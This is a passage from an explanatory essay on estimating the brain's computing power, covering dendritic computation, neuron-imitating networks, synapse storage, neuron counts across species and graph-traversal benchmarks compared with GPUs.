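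Researchers still disagree about how many of a neuron's branches should count as separate units. In simulations in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025), a human neuron from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 for a rat neuron. Hu and colleagues note that other proposals for the unit range from whole dendritic regions to the spines that carry individual synapses.

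### Exclusive-or in a single neuron

Exclusive-or, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on, is the standard example of a function that a point neuron cannot compute. According to *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* (2024), the first artificial networks, called perceptrons, could compute AND, OR and NOT but not exclusive-or.

A neuron that only adds up its weighted inputs and fires at a threshold cannot compute exclusive-or, which requires it to fire when either of two inputs is on alone but not when both are. Suppose the inputs have weights $a$ and $b$, and the neuron fires when its total reaches a positive threshold $\theta$. It must fire for either input alone, so $a \geq \theta$ and $b \geq \theta$. With both inputs on, the total is at least $2\theta$, so the neuron fires when it should stay silent. Avoiding this takes either an extra layer or a unit whose response falls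 when its input gets too strong.

Gidon and colleagues (2020) found a response of the second type in human dendrites. *Active Dendrites and Local Field Potentials* (2021) reports that they used slices of brain tissue removed during surgery on patients with epilepsy or tumours. Some dendrites produced a calcium-driven spike that was largest when the input just reached threshold and smaller when the input was stronger. In the team's computer model of a neuron with this response, the dendrite spiked when either of two input pathways was active but not when both were.

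The recordings therefore support the unusual dendritic response, but the exclusive-or result comes from the model. In the version in the 2025 review of human neurons, only the apical dendrite behaves like exclusive-or, while the cell body, which sends the output, behaves like an ordinary OR.

Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, tested whether the effect could reach the cell body and persist under more realistic input. In their simulations, strong combined input held the dendrite at a voltage too high for it to spike, which silenced the cell body too. The effect appeared in all three human neuron shapes they modelled, whether the synapses were close together or far apart. It required the inputs to arrive at scattered times, and collapsed when all the synapses in a pathway fired at the same instant.

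This is good evidence that a point neuron can be too simple a model. It doesn't show that a neuron needs much computing power, because a digital computer performs exclusive-or on two bits in a single logic operation.

### A deep network that imitates one neuron

A much larger figure comes from a study by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London (2021). They trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed simulated neuron and looked for the smallest network that could do it well. Beniaguev reprints the study in his doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023).

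The simulated neuron was a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, divided into 639 compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels. Each compartment had one excitatory and one inhibitory input. The team sent in random spikes equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses each receiving one spike per second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses each receiving four. The neuron fired about once a second. The networks trained on more than 200 hours of simulated activity and learned to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given millisecond, using only its recent input.

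The team scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The team counted 0.991 as a good fit.

| Simulated neuron | Artificial network | Input history used | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point neuron with 100 synapses | 1 hidden unit | 80 ms | 0.997 |
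| Layer 5 neuron without NMDA receptors | 1 hidden layer, 128 units | 43 ms | 0.9913 |
| Layer 5 neuron with NMDA receptors | 1 hidden layer, 128 units | 43 ms | 0.9769 |
| Layer 5 neuron with NMDA receptors | 7 layers, 128 channels each | 153 ms | 0.9911 |

The successful networks for the full neuron had five to eight layers. When the team removed the NMDA receptors and raised the input rates to keep the neuron firing about once a second, a single hidden layer was enough. The cell's shape also mattered, since the neuron was easier to predict when the synapses were confined to the branches near the cell body. Four hidden units were enough for a single branch with nine synapses from a different cell.

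The number of layers needed depends on how much accuracy the team required. With the NMDA receptors in place, a network with one hidden layer had an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.991 for the seven-layer network. For a neuron that fires once per second, milliseconds without a spike outnumber those with one by 999 to 1, so even this small drop in AUC can mean many more false alarms. The cutoff the team chose for the seven-layer network wrongly flags 0.2% of silent milliseconds, or about two per second, though a prediction that is off by a single millisecond also counts as a false alarm.

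### From one neuron to a whole brain

Carlsmith worked out what the seven-layer network would cost to run. It performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond of activity:

$$10^7 \times 2 \times 1{,}000 = 2 \times 10^{10} \text{ FLOP/s per neuron}$$

For 10¹¹ neurons the total is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times his central estimate for the brain.

This multiplication treats every neuron as a large cortical pyramidal cell, but most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and the study did not model those. Beniaguev and his colleagues also call the size of their network an upper bound, because a better search might find a smaller one.

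*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a much smaller network that imitates the same simulated neuron to the same standard of accuracy. The earlier network had no memory, so it had to reprocess the recent input at every step. The new one keeps a small set of values that fade over time, and it needed about 53,000 parameters instead of 10 million. A version that first adds up neighbouring synapses, as a dendritic branch might, met the standard with about 8,000, and in one configuration with only 5,329. At two operations per parameter per millisecond, 8,000 parameters come to roughly 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP/s per neuron. The implied total for the brain is more than a thousand times lower than before, even though both networks imitate the same neuron.

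The table below compares these two networks with other neuron models. Apart from the row for Spieler and colleagues, the figures are Carlsmith's, and he calls the last one especially rough.

| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit, updated every 10 ms | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model, two equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
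| Hodgkin–Huxley model, ion channels but no dendrites | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |
| Network with 8,000 parameters by Spieler and colleagues | about 16 million | about 10¹⁸ |
| Seven-layer network by Beniaguev and colleagues | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Detailed simulation that both networks imitate | 10¹³ | 10²⁴ |

Carlsmith also reports an argument from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, that dendrites cannot add very much computation. A point neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 additions and one nonlinear function, which Carlsmith counts as 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear function, raises the total only to 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more of these branching units than inputs, so the total can grow at most about elevenfold.

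The argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes the computer processes every input at every time step, whereas the low estimates for the brain count an operation only when a spike arrives. If 1,000 inputs each spike once per second, about one spike arrives per millisecond, and a hundred dendritic functions updated every millisecond would then account for most of the computation. Carlsmith accepts that this could raise the compute estimate a hundredfold or more, unless a computer can also skip most of those updates.

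### The cost of imitation and the cost of the job

All of these figures measure the computation needed to reproduce what a neuron does, which can be far more than its job requires. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't do everything a supercomputer can. Similarly, simulating a transistor's physics takes a lot of calculation, although in a logic gate the transistor only needs to be on or off.

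Some neurons have jobs that biologists understand well enough to make this comparison. In locusts, one neuron helps the animal jump away from approaching objects. Researchers think that its dendrites and cell body carry out a logarithm, an addition and a multiplication through complicated electrical processes. A computer could do the same arithmetic directly. In crabs and related animals, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that move the stomach, and models with very different synapse strengths and cell properties produce nearly the same rhythm. But Eve Marder, who studies this circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological details also help it change smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models fail to capture. A simple model that reproduces the rhythms may therefore still miss other things the circuit does.

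Some neurons in the barn owl's auditory system come close to the point-neuron model. *Diverse processing underlying frequency integration in midbrain neurons of barn owls* (2021) found cells in an area where owls learn to link sounds with directions that add their inputs linearly and then apply one nonlinear function.

Predicting every spike to the millisecond may also be a stricter standard than real neurons meet. One study that Carlsmith cites repeatedly injected the same fluctuating current into living layer 5 pyramidal neurons and predicted their spikes with a model of only two compartments. The model predicted 50% of the spikes, which was 72% of the best possible score, because the neurons' own responses matched only about 70% of the time from one trial to the next. Injecting current directly skipped most of the processing of synaptic input, but the result suggests that a model with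 perfect timing would reproduce some detail that the brain cannot rely on.

There are also reasons to think that a neuron's computation is complex. Recordings from living animals found dendritic spikes five to ten times as often as spikes at the cell body. Such frequent spikes use a lot of energy, so they probably would not have persisted through evolution if they did nothing useful. A neuron's simple output also doesn't prove that the computation behind it is simple. Carlsmith gives the example of a 240-digit number that fits in about 800 bits but took around 900 years of processor time to factor into two primes.

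### How to tell whether the detail matters

How much computing a neuron does depends on whether a simpler neuron could take over its role without the animal or the network performing worse. Better predictions of spikes won't settle this, and in most of the brain nobody knows what role a given neuron has.

As a direct test, Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed training a single neuron on a task thought to need a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. They suggested first training the artificial copy, whose settings a computer can adjust efficiently, and then transferring the solution to the biological model. Success in a living cell would be strong evidence that point neurons leave out something important. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a biological neuron could do it.

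Spieler and colleagues trained their artificial neuron on difficult tasks. In one, the model had to decide whether a path connects two dots in an image, which it received as a sequence of about 16,000 pixels. It scored 77%. We can infer little about biological neurons from this result, because the trained model was much larger than the one needed to imitate a cortical cell, and few neuroscientists think a neuron could use its training method. Spieler and colleagues themselves warn against drawing conclusions from their results about what single neurons can learn.

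Beniaguev's thesis outlines a test in which researchers would build whole networks of realistic neurons, give them a task, and find out which biological features the networks need. If a network of simple neurons using the same total amount of computation did equally well, the extra detail would not justify a higher estimate. If the simple network consistently did worse on tasks that animals perform, the higher estimates would gain real support.

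### How many bits a synapse stores

Synapses raise a similar problem with memory. The best-known estimate of how precisely a synapse can hold a value comes from *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015). It relies on the fact that larger synapses tend to be stronger. The team searched electron-microscope images of rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory, for places where one axon formed two or more synapses on the same dendrite. These synapses had the same history of activity on both sides, so a perfectly precise learning process should have made them the same size. The team estimated the actual precision from how much their sizes differed.

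The next step is to divide the whole range of synapse sizes into steps that are just wide enough to tell apart despite those differences. If there are $n$ steps, a synapse can store at most $\log_2 n$ bits. The result was 26 sizes:

$$\log_2 26 \approx 4.7 \text{ bits}$$

The standard for telling sizes apart was fairly loose, since an ideal observer would correctly judge whether a value was above or below a boundary 69% of the time. At 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would hold about 60 to 600 terabytes.

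Later work on the mouse suggests that learning may use much less of this capacity. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (2022) reports that synapse sizes in a map of connections in the visual cortex fit the sum of two parts, one with only two possible values and one that varies continuously. When two synapses joined the same pair of cells, their two-valued parts were highly correlated but their continuous parts were not. If learning sets only the two-valued part and the rest is mostly random drift, a synapse's size holds about one bit of learned information. The two studies looked at different species and brain regions, so both could be right about the synapses they measured.

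Even if we knew exactly how many bits a synapse stores, it would not be equivalent to a parameter in an artificial network. Bartol and colleagues measured pairs of synapses with the same history and found that both held nearly the same value, so counting both counts much of the same information twice. The effect of a synapse also depends on where it sits on the dendrite and what its neighbours are doing. Beniaguev's thesis cites evidence that around 90% of the excitatory synapses on a neuron have almost no effect on the cell body.

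Brains also store information through the choice of which cells to connect. Beniaguev cites images in which each spine had about ten other axons within reach. A choice among ten partners can hold up to $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, nearly as much as the highest estimate for synapse size. Most artificial networks have fixed connections and store what they learn only in the weights.

*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (2014) adds that these calculations give only upper limits, because they assume an observer who can inspect every synapse directly. Unlike a computer, which can read each parameter exactly as stored, a brain has to recover its memories through the firing of noisy neurons and may get back much less than its synapses could hold.

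### Neuromodulators and glia

Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that spread through tissue, can change how a neuron responds to its inputs and whether its synapses learn. The same neuron may therefore compute different things at different times, so a model that leaves these chemicals out could behave wrongly. Including them may not take much arithmetic, since many of their effects last for seconds or longer.

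Glia can also affect how synapses change, but their contribution and that of the chemistry inside neurons are harder to quantify. Carlsmith cites one estimate of a million chemical "computations" per second in each neuron, or 10¹⁷ per second for the whole brain, but nobody has shown that one of these is equivalent to one FLOP.

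## Neuron counts across animals and what they predict

People also use neuron counts without converting them into operations. They argue that if animals with more neurons are cleverer, then the count measures capability, and a machine with more parts than a brain should be more capable than the brain. Biologists can now test whether animals with more neurons are cleverer, because they have comparable counts for more than 200 species.

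### How to count neurons

In the older method, stereology, researchers cut a brain into thin slices, count the cells inside small frames spread across the slices, and scale up to the whole volume. The result depends on how well the frames represent the rest of the tissue, which is a problem in large brains because cell density varies from place to place.

The isotropic fractionator, which Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced in 2005, avoids the problem by destroying the tissue. A researcher grinds a block of brain in detergent, which dissolves the cell membranes but leaves the nuclei whole. Shaking the liquid spreads the nuclei evenly, so a few drops represent the entire block. One fluorescent stain makes every nucleus visible under a microscope, and a second marks only those that contain NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of neurons. Then

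$$\text{neurons} = \text{nuclei per millilitre} \times \text{millilitres} \times \text{fraction with NeuN}$$

If a block makes 50 millilitres of liquid with 10 million nuclei per millilitre, and 30% of the nuclei carry NeuN, the block contained 150 million neurons.

A large brain has to be divided into many such blocks. For *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) cut the cortex of one half of a whale's brain into 148 blocks, counted each separately and doubled the total. Side-by-side tests have found that the method agrees with careful stereology. According to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, it can give reliable totals as long as the stain identifies the cells correctly. Counts from different laboratories can still disagree badly. *A Cell Atlas for the Mouse Brain* compared published figures for the same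 brain regions and found that they typically differed by a factor of 1.8, and in some cases by a factor of 13.

### The 86 billion figure

In *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), the mathematician Alain Goriely recounts how estimates for the human brain went from 3 billion neurons in 1895 to a trillion in 1981, then settled at 100 billion around 1991 without a clear study to support the number. The figure of 86 billion dates from 2009, when Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues dissolved the brains of four men aged 50 to 71.

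They published the average, the spread and the range, from which Goriely worked out the four counts: 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. Four brains don't fix an average very precisely. The standard 95% confidence interval is

$$86.1 \pm 3.18 \times \frac{8.1}{\sqrt{4}} \approx 86 \pm 13 \text{ billion}$$

where 8.1 billion is the standard deviation and 3.18 is the multiplier for a sample of four. The average for men could therefore be anywhere from about 73 to 99 billion.

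In 2013, Lent's group published neuron counts for five women aged 71 to 84, obtained with the same method. The counts ranged from 62 to 72 billion and averaged 67 billion. Nobody knows why the two studies differ so much. The women were older and had lighter brains, but brain weight did not predict neuron number among the five. The laboratories may also have made different systematic errors. Goriely adds that some types of neuron lack NeuN, which would make both sets of counts too low.

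Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the figure and stressed how hard it is to study human brains after death, though he too recommended using it cautiously. Christopher von Bartheld, who has also worked on cell counting, replied to Goriely as well. According to Darwinian Conservatism's *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), he conceded that no two brains are alike but thought rough estimates and ranges were still useful. Neither reply adds brains to the sample, so "somewhere between 60 and 100 billion" is fairer than 86 billion.

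The dispute hardly affects estimates of the brain's computing power. The highest of the nine counts is about 1.5 times the lowest, while the number of operations per spike is uncertain by a factor of a hundred. The dispute matters more in comparisons between species, because many of the animal figures each come from a single specimen.

### Three ways to rank brains

The table gives whole-brain counts where they exist, and counts for the cerebral cortex, which biologists associate with the most complex thinking. All figures come from dissolved tissue except those marked as stereology.

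| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3,608 g | – | 37.2 billion (stereology) |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 57 billion | 3.2 billion; 12.8 billion (stereology) |
| Human (men) | 1,509 g | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | – | 6 to 7 billion |
| Baboon | 152 g | – | 2.9 billion |
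| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | – | 1.7 billion |

Elephants rank first by brain mass and humans fourth. Elephants also have many more neurons in total than humans. Humans rank first by cortical neurons only if the stereological count for the pilot whale is wrong.

Adjusting for body size is one way to make brain mass a better predictor of cognitive ability. The encephalization quotient divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body size. Humans have the highest quotient, about 7 or 8, while an African elephant has 1.3. But the quotient ranks capuchin monkeys above the great apes, although apes behave more flexibly.

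### The elephant's cerebellum

Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found that 97.5% of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement and takes part in some cognitive tasks. The elephant they examined had 45 neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, while most mammals have about four. At the usual ratio, it would have about 24 billion cerebellar neurons, so it has well over 200 billion extra. The team suggests that the extra neurons process signals from the trunk or the very low sounds that elephants use to communicate.

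The elephant count is good evidence against ranking animals by total neurons. It also led Herculano-Houzel to revise her proposal that cognitive ability tracks the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum. The elephant has about three times as many of these as a human, so she and her colleagues then argued for the cortex alone. The revision is reasonable, since extra neurons for a trunk need not make an animal better at solving problems. But the revised claim came after the elephant count, so it cannot be credited with predicting that result.

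### The case for cortical neurons

Herculano-Houzel starts from the idea that neurons are the brain's basic information-processing units, so a brain with more of them in the right place can do more. Her central finding is that brain size is a poor guide to how many there are. In most mammals, neurons grow larger and sparser as the cortex gains more of them. In primates they stay nearly as small and dense. Her scaling rules express the difference as equations, with $M$ for brain mass in grams and $N$ for the number of cortical neurons:

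$$N \approx 25 \text{ million} \times M^{0.6} \quad \text{(even-toed hoofed mammals and whales)}$$

$$N \approx 27 \text{ million} \times M^{0.933} \quad \text{(primates)}$$

Doubling the mass of a primate brain adds about 91% more cortical neurons, while doubling the mass of a hoofed mammal's brain adds 52%. A primate can therefore have more cortical neurons than an animal with a much heavier brain. On this account, explaining human abilities doesn't require a special kind of brain tissue. Humans have the largest brains and so the most cortical neurons of any primate, about twice as many as a gorilla or an orangutan and nearly ten times as many as a rhesus monkey.

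The rules are approximate even for the animals they were derived from. The primate equation predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons for a human, about 50% more than the 16.3 billion counted. Human counts also vary widely. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and the lowest figure for an individual is 7.2 billion, below the 9 billion reported for gorillas. The ranking of species by average count may still hold, but one brain's count would be a poor predictor of whether that individual could learn to talk.

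### The dispute over whales

Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, used stereology to estimate neuron counts in ten long-finned pilot whales, members of the dolphin family. The whales averaged 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, which is about twice the human figure. The researchers concluded that comparing cortical neuron counts across distantly related groups of animals reveals little about cognition.

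Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, who include Herculano-Houzel, think the whale counts are far too high. For a brain of the average mass in the pilot whale study, the equation for hoofed mammals and whales predicts about 3.5 billion cortical neurons, less than a tenth of the published number. The minke whale they examined had 3.2 billion, close to the predicted 2.9 billion and a quarter of an earlier stereological estimate for the species. They attribute the high counts to sparse sampling. The earlier minke study counted at most 215 neurons per brain, in 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices. The pilot whale study counted an average of 198 neurons per animal, so each counted neuron represented nearly 190 million in the estimate.

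Sparse sampling makes an estimate unreliable, but not obviously too high. If chance were the main problem, some of the ten pilot whales should have had very low counts, but the lowest was 29 billion. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues also point out that the two methods roughly agree on the number of other cells in the minke cortex, which suggests that neither went badly wrong. But the methods could still roughly agree if the stain had missed 9.6 billion neurons, enough to explain the whole gap between them. The fractionator would have counted those neurons among the 133 billion other cells, raising that total by only about 8%.

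The lower count fits the pattern for related animals much better and is probably more accurate, although it comes from half of one whale's brain. The most direct test would be to count a pilot whale's neurons with the fractionator. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues accept that the high counts, if correct, would refute the claim that the number of cortical neurons is the most direct predictor of cognitive ability.

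Even with correct neuron counts, researchers would lack a good measure of whale intelligence to compare them with. Mortensen and colleagues describe the cognitive abilities of pilot whales as unknown, and most dolphin research concerns captive bottlenose dolphins. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues rank whales between monkeys and great apes, but they base this prediction on the neuron count, so it cannot also be evidence for the theory.

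The ranking is also based on the assumption that one cortical neuron can do about as much as another. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues note that the minke whale's cortical neurons have shorter, less branched dendrites and fewer spines than a giraffe's, which would give them fewer inputs and less local processing. Neurons in the elephant's cortex are on average 10 to 40 times larger than in other mammals. If dendrites do a large share of a neuron's computing, two brains with equal neuron counts could differ greatly in what they can do.

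### Tests of self-control

*The comparative science of “self-control”* describes the best-known attempt to relate brains to behaviour across many species, in which MacLean and colleagues gave the same two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. In one, an animal learned that food was always in a certain place, then watched the experimenter move it somewhere else. It failed if it searched the old place. In the other, an animal learned to reach into the side of an opaque cylinder for food. The experimenters then replaced the cylinder with a transparent one, and the animal failed if it reached straight for the visible food and bumped into the wall.

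Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, and the size of an animal's social group was a weak one. But brain volume is not a neuron count, and the link with performance did not appear in every group of animals. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* points to MacLean and colleagues' separate results for anthropoid primates (monkeys, apes and humans). Among these, the link between brain size and performance was statistically significant, with a probability below 1% of arising by chance if there were no real link. Among other mammals that probability was 71%, so the data give no evidence of a link. Only the anthropoid primates did better than guessing on the task with the moved food.

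MacLean and colleagues tested very few birds. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, a later study, helped fill this gap. It found that these birds performed similarly to great apes despite having much smaller brains, so brain mass is not a general measure of this ability.

### Why small bird brains do so well

Neuron counts offer a partial explanation. *Bird brains*, a commentary on the raven study, reports that Olkowicz and colleagues dissolved the brains of parrots and songbirds (the group that includes crows) and found about twice as many neurons as in primate brains of similar mass, with a larger share in the forebrain. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* uses the same data to compare the cerebellum with the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to a mammal's cortex. For every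 100 neurons in the cerebellum, parrots have about 160 in the pallium and songbirds 98, compared with 26 in mammals.

Density cannot be the whole explanation, because a raven's brain weighs far less than a tenth as much as a chimpanzee's and so has many fewer neurons even at twice the usual density. Either the birds get more out of each neuron or the task is too easy to separate them from apes. The second is a serious possibility because the cylinder task only requires an animal to hold back a movement, which takes much less self-control than giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. Parrots are among the best animals at waiting for a larger reward, yet the full title of *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* raises the possibility that the cylinder task is a poor test of them.

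Other researchers measure problem solving in the wild. According to *Behavioral flexibility*, Lefebvre and colleagues counted published reports of birds finding food in new ways and compared the counts with forebrain size, after allowing for overall body and brain size. The two correlated across 17 orders of birds in North America and the British Isles, and again in Australasia. Biologists have found similar relationships in primates and carnivores.

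These studies disagree about which brain measure best predicts behaviour. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates* reports that innovation in birds correlates with brain size relative to the body but not with absolute brain size, because ostriches, emus and turkeys have large brains but innovate little. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a newer survey by Sol and colleagues, which found that innovation correlates with both measures and with the number of neurons in the pallium. Of these studies, the survey supports neuron counts most directly, because it relates the counts themselves to behaviour. However, species with more neurons in the pallium also tend to have larger brains, so the correlation alone doesn't show which of the two accounts for innovation.

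*The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, the largest collection of counts, covers 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals. For a given body mass, bird brains are about six times as large as reptile brains, and mammal brains about eight times as large. Birds and mammals also pack their neurons more densely. Larger brain size and higher neuron density evolved together, along with the other differences between these two groups and reptiles.

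### Differences among people

Comparisons within one species avoid many of these problems because the brains share the same architecture. Among people, brain size correlates to some degree with cognitive ability. Neuron number need not explain this correlation, although it is often taken as support for neuron counts, because larger brains within a species may not have more neurons. Of the five women whose counts Goriely analysed, the one with the second-lightest brain had the most neurons and the one with the second-heaviest had the fewest. Five brains are too few to generalize from, but a larger study of mice also found that individuals with bigger brains did not have more neurons.

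### From animals to machines

Within a group such as the primates, neuron counts can help predict differences in ability because much else is roughly constant. The brains have similar types of cell in similar arrangements, working at similar speeds, and every animal has spent its life learning from its body and surroundings. A biologist who knew only the number of cortical neurons in a newly discovered monkey could make a sensible guess about how its abilities would compare with those of other monkeys.

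The guess gets worse as those conditions change. Elephants use most of their neurons for something different, and crows match apes despite having far fewer neurons. A computer differs in every condition, and even which units to count is unclear. A Rubin GPU ranks above an elephant if we count its 336 billion transistors, but below a roundworm with about 300 neurons if we count its 224 processor blocks. Counting the units of the network it runs seems more sensible, but none of the animal studies indicates how many neurons a faster unit is equivalent to.

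Ranking systems by their number of parts cannot distinguish a trained system from an untrained one. An image classifier has the same number of units and connections before and after training, but before training it does no better than guessing.

Neuron counts show how many biological neurons are enough for a human mind. The woman with the lowest count in Lent's study had 62 billion and no cognitive impairment, so 86 billion are not necessary.

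## Moving signals: communication rates and brain-sized simulations

Neuron counts and arithmetic rates both leave out the work of moving signals. In large computers, that work often limits the speed of the whole machine. It also takes a lot of energy in the brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) estimates that communication uses at least 10% of the brain's energy.

### Following the links of a graph

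Traversed edges per second (TEPS) measures how fast a computer follows the links in a very large graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). The Graph 500 list ranks supercomputers by TEPS. Each machine builds a random graph and searches it from 64 randomly chosen starting nodes. Each search reaches every node one link away, then every node two links away, and so on until there are no new nodes to find. The score is the number of edges divided by the time taken. The search needs hardly any arithmetic, and nearly all the time is spent looking up where each edge leads and passing messages between processors that hold different parts of the graph.

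Nobody can run this test on a brain, but a brain is already a graph, with neurons as nodes and synapses as edges. Each spike that passes through a synapse traverses one edge. AI Impacts took 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second:

$$1.8 \times 10^{14} \times 0.1 = 0.18 \times 10^{14} \text{ TEPS}$$

$$3.2 \times 10^{14} \times 2 = 6.4 \times 10^{14} \text{ TEPS}$$

This is the $N \times r$ of the earlier formula without $c$, the number of operations per spike. It still needs a conversion factor, but AI Impacts uses one traversal per spike, which is easier to defend than any figure in FLOP. A spike carries little information beyond its timing, and doubling the timing's precision adds only one bit. One of the group's researchers expected the difference between a spike and a traversal to be less than a factor of two.

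The estimate has other weaknesses. It assumes that synapses fire at the same average rate as neurons, which is wrong if neurons that fire often tend to have more or fewer synapses than those that fire rarely. It also ignores communication within neurons, including whatever the dendrites do. And it doesn't provide independent evidence of how much computation the brain does, because the group derived its FLOPS estimate from this same figure.

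### A record inside the brain's range

In 2015 the best machine on the list, an American supercomputer called Sequoia, reached 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, concluded that the brain was between one and thirty times as powerful as Sequoia. Grace guessed that the price of TEPS would fall tenfold every four years, which would bring the price of matching the brain's TEPS down to $100 an hour between about 2022 and 2029.

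Machines have since moved well into the range estimated for the brain. According to NVIDIA, a cluster of 8,192 H100 GPUs topped the November 2025 Graph 500 list with 4.1 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, on a graph of 2.2 trillion nodes and 35 trillion edges. The June 2025 leader, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, needed 152,064 separate computers to reach half that rate. The new record is 23 times the low estimate for the brain and about two-thirds of the high one. At that speed, the cluster traverses its whole graph in less than a tenth of a second.

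None of this gives the cluster a brain's abilities. Its graph is random and encodes nothing, and the search would run at the same speed whatever the edges represented. Grace therefore made the forecast conditional, predicting that human-level AI should arrive along with cheap TEPS if hardware of this kind is enough to produce it.

Even for communication alone, the benchmark is only a loose match for the brain. Its nodes have 32 links on average, while AI Impacts estimates that a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400, counting both incoming and outgoing synapses. AI Impacts doesn't expect this difference to matter much, because search time depends mainly on the total number of links, and the benchmark's random links should be harder to follow than the brain's more local ones.

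The size of the graph is a bigger problem. The brain has five to nine times as many edges as the record graph. It takes 37 bits to identify one neuron among 86 billion, so an uncompressed list of where 1.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses lead would fill about 830 terabytes. The cluster's GPUs have 655 terabytes of memory in total. Compression might make the list fit, but a working model would also need the strength of every synapse.

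The search is also easier to run efficiently than spike passing. It crosses the graph in a small number of very large waves, so software can bundle messages together, as NVIDIA's does. A simulated brain has to exchange spikes every millisecond or so, however few there are, and each exchange adds a delay. Many programs on the list also take a legitimate shortcut by ignoring the remaining edges to a node once the search has reached it, although the score still includes those edges. A brain simulation has to process every synapse that carries a spike, even if another synapse has already delivered one to the same neuron.

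A computer, however, can load a different graph and search that instead, and nobody knows how to use a brain that flexibly.

The brain is still far more energy-efficient. Using 20 watts to reach 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, it performs between 900 billion and 32 trillion traversals per second per watt. The best machine for small graphs in Graph 500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), a ranking by energy efficiency, performs 22 billion, so the brain is 40 to 1,400 times as efficient. The machine was searching a graph with only about a billion edges, and larger graphs require a computer to send messages over longer distances, which uses more energy.

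### Why spikes are hard on memory

When a neuron in a simulation fires, the program looks up that neuron's list of target neurons. Each entry gives the target's location in memory and the weight of the synapse. The program fetches the target's running total from that location, adds the weight and writes the new total back. The list can be stored in one block of memory, but the targets can be almost anywhere. With 6,000 synapses per neuron, a single spike can require one addition at each of thousands of scattered locations.

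Memory chips are bad at this because they deliver data in blocks. If the processor needs a 4-byte total and the memory delivers 32 bytes at a time, seven-eighths of the transfer is wasted. A language model is much easier to serve because its weights are stored in order, so every byte in a block is useful, and the processor can read a weight once and apply it to many users' requests. GPUs were developed for dense, regular work like this. NVIDIA acknowledges that until recently the largest graph problems still ran on ordinary processors.

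A rough calculation shows how lopsided the demands are. It uses the earlier figures of 86 billion neurons, 6,000 synapses per neuron and 3.6 × 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second. It assumes that each synapse takes up 8 bytes, and that each spike through a synapse requires one addition and moves 40 bytes (the 8-byte entry and a 32-byte block containing the target's total). The table compares the resulting requirements with the specifications of a Rubin GPU.

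| Resource | Needed for one brain in real time | Supplied by one Rubin | Rubins needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (32-bit) | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ bytes per second | 2.2 × 10¹³ bytes per second | about 650 |
| Memory capacity | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 2.9 × 10¹¹ bytes | about 14,000 |

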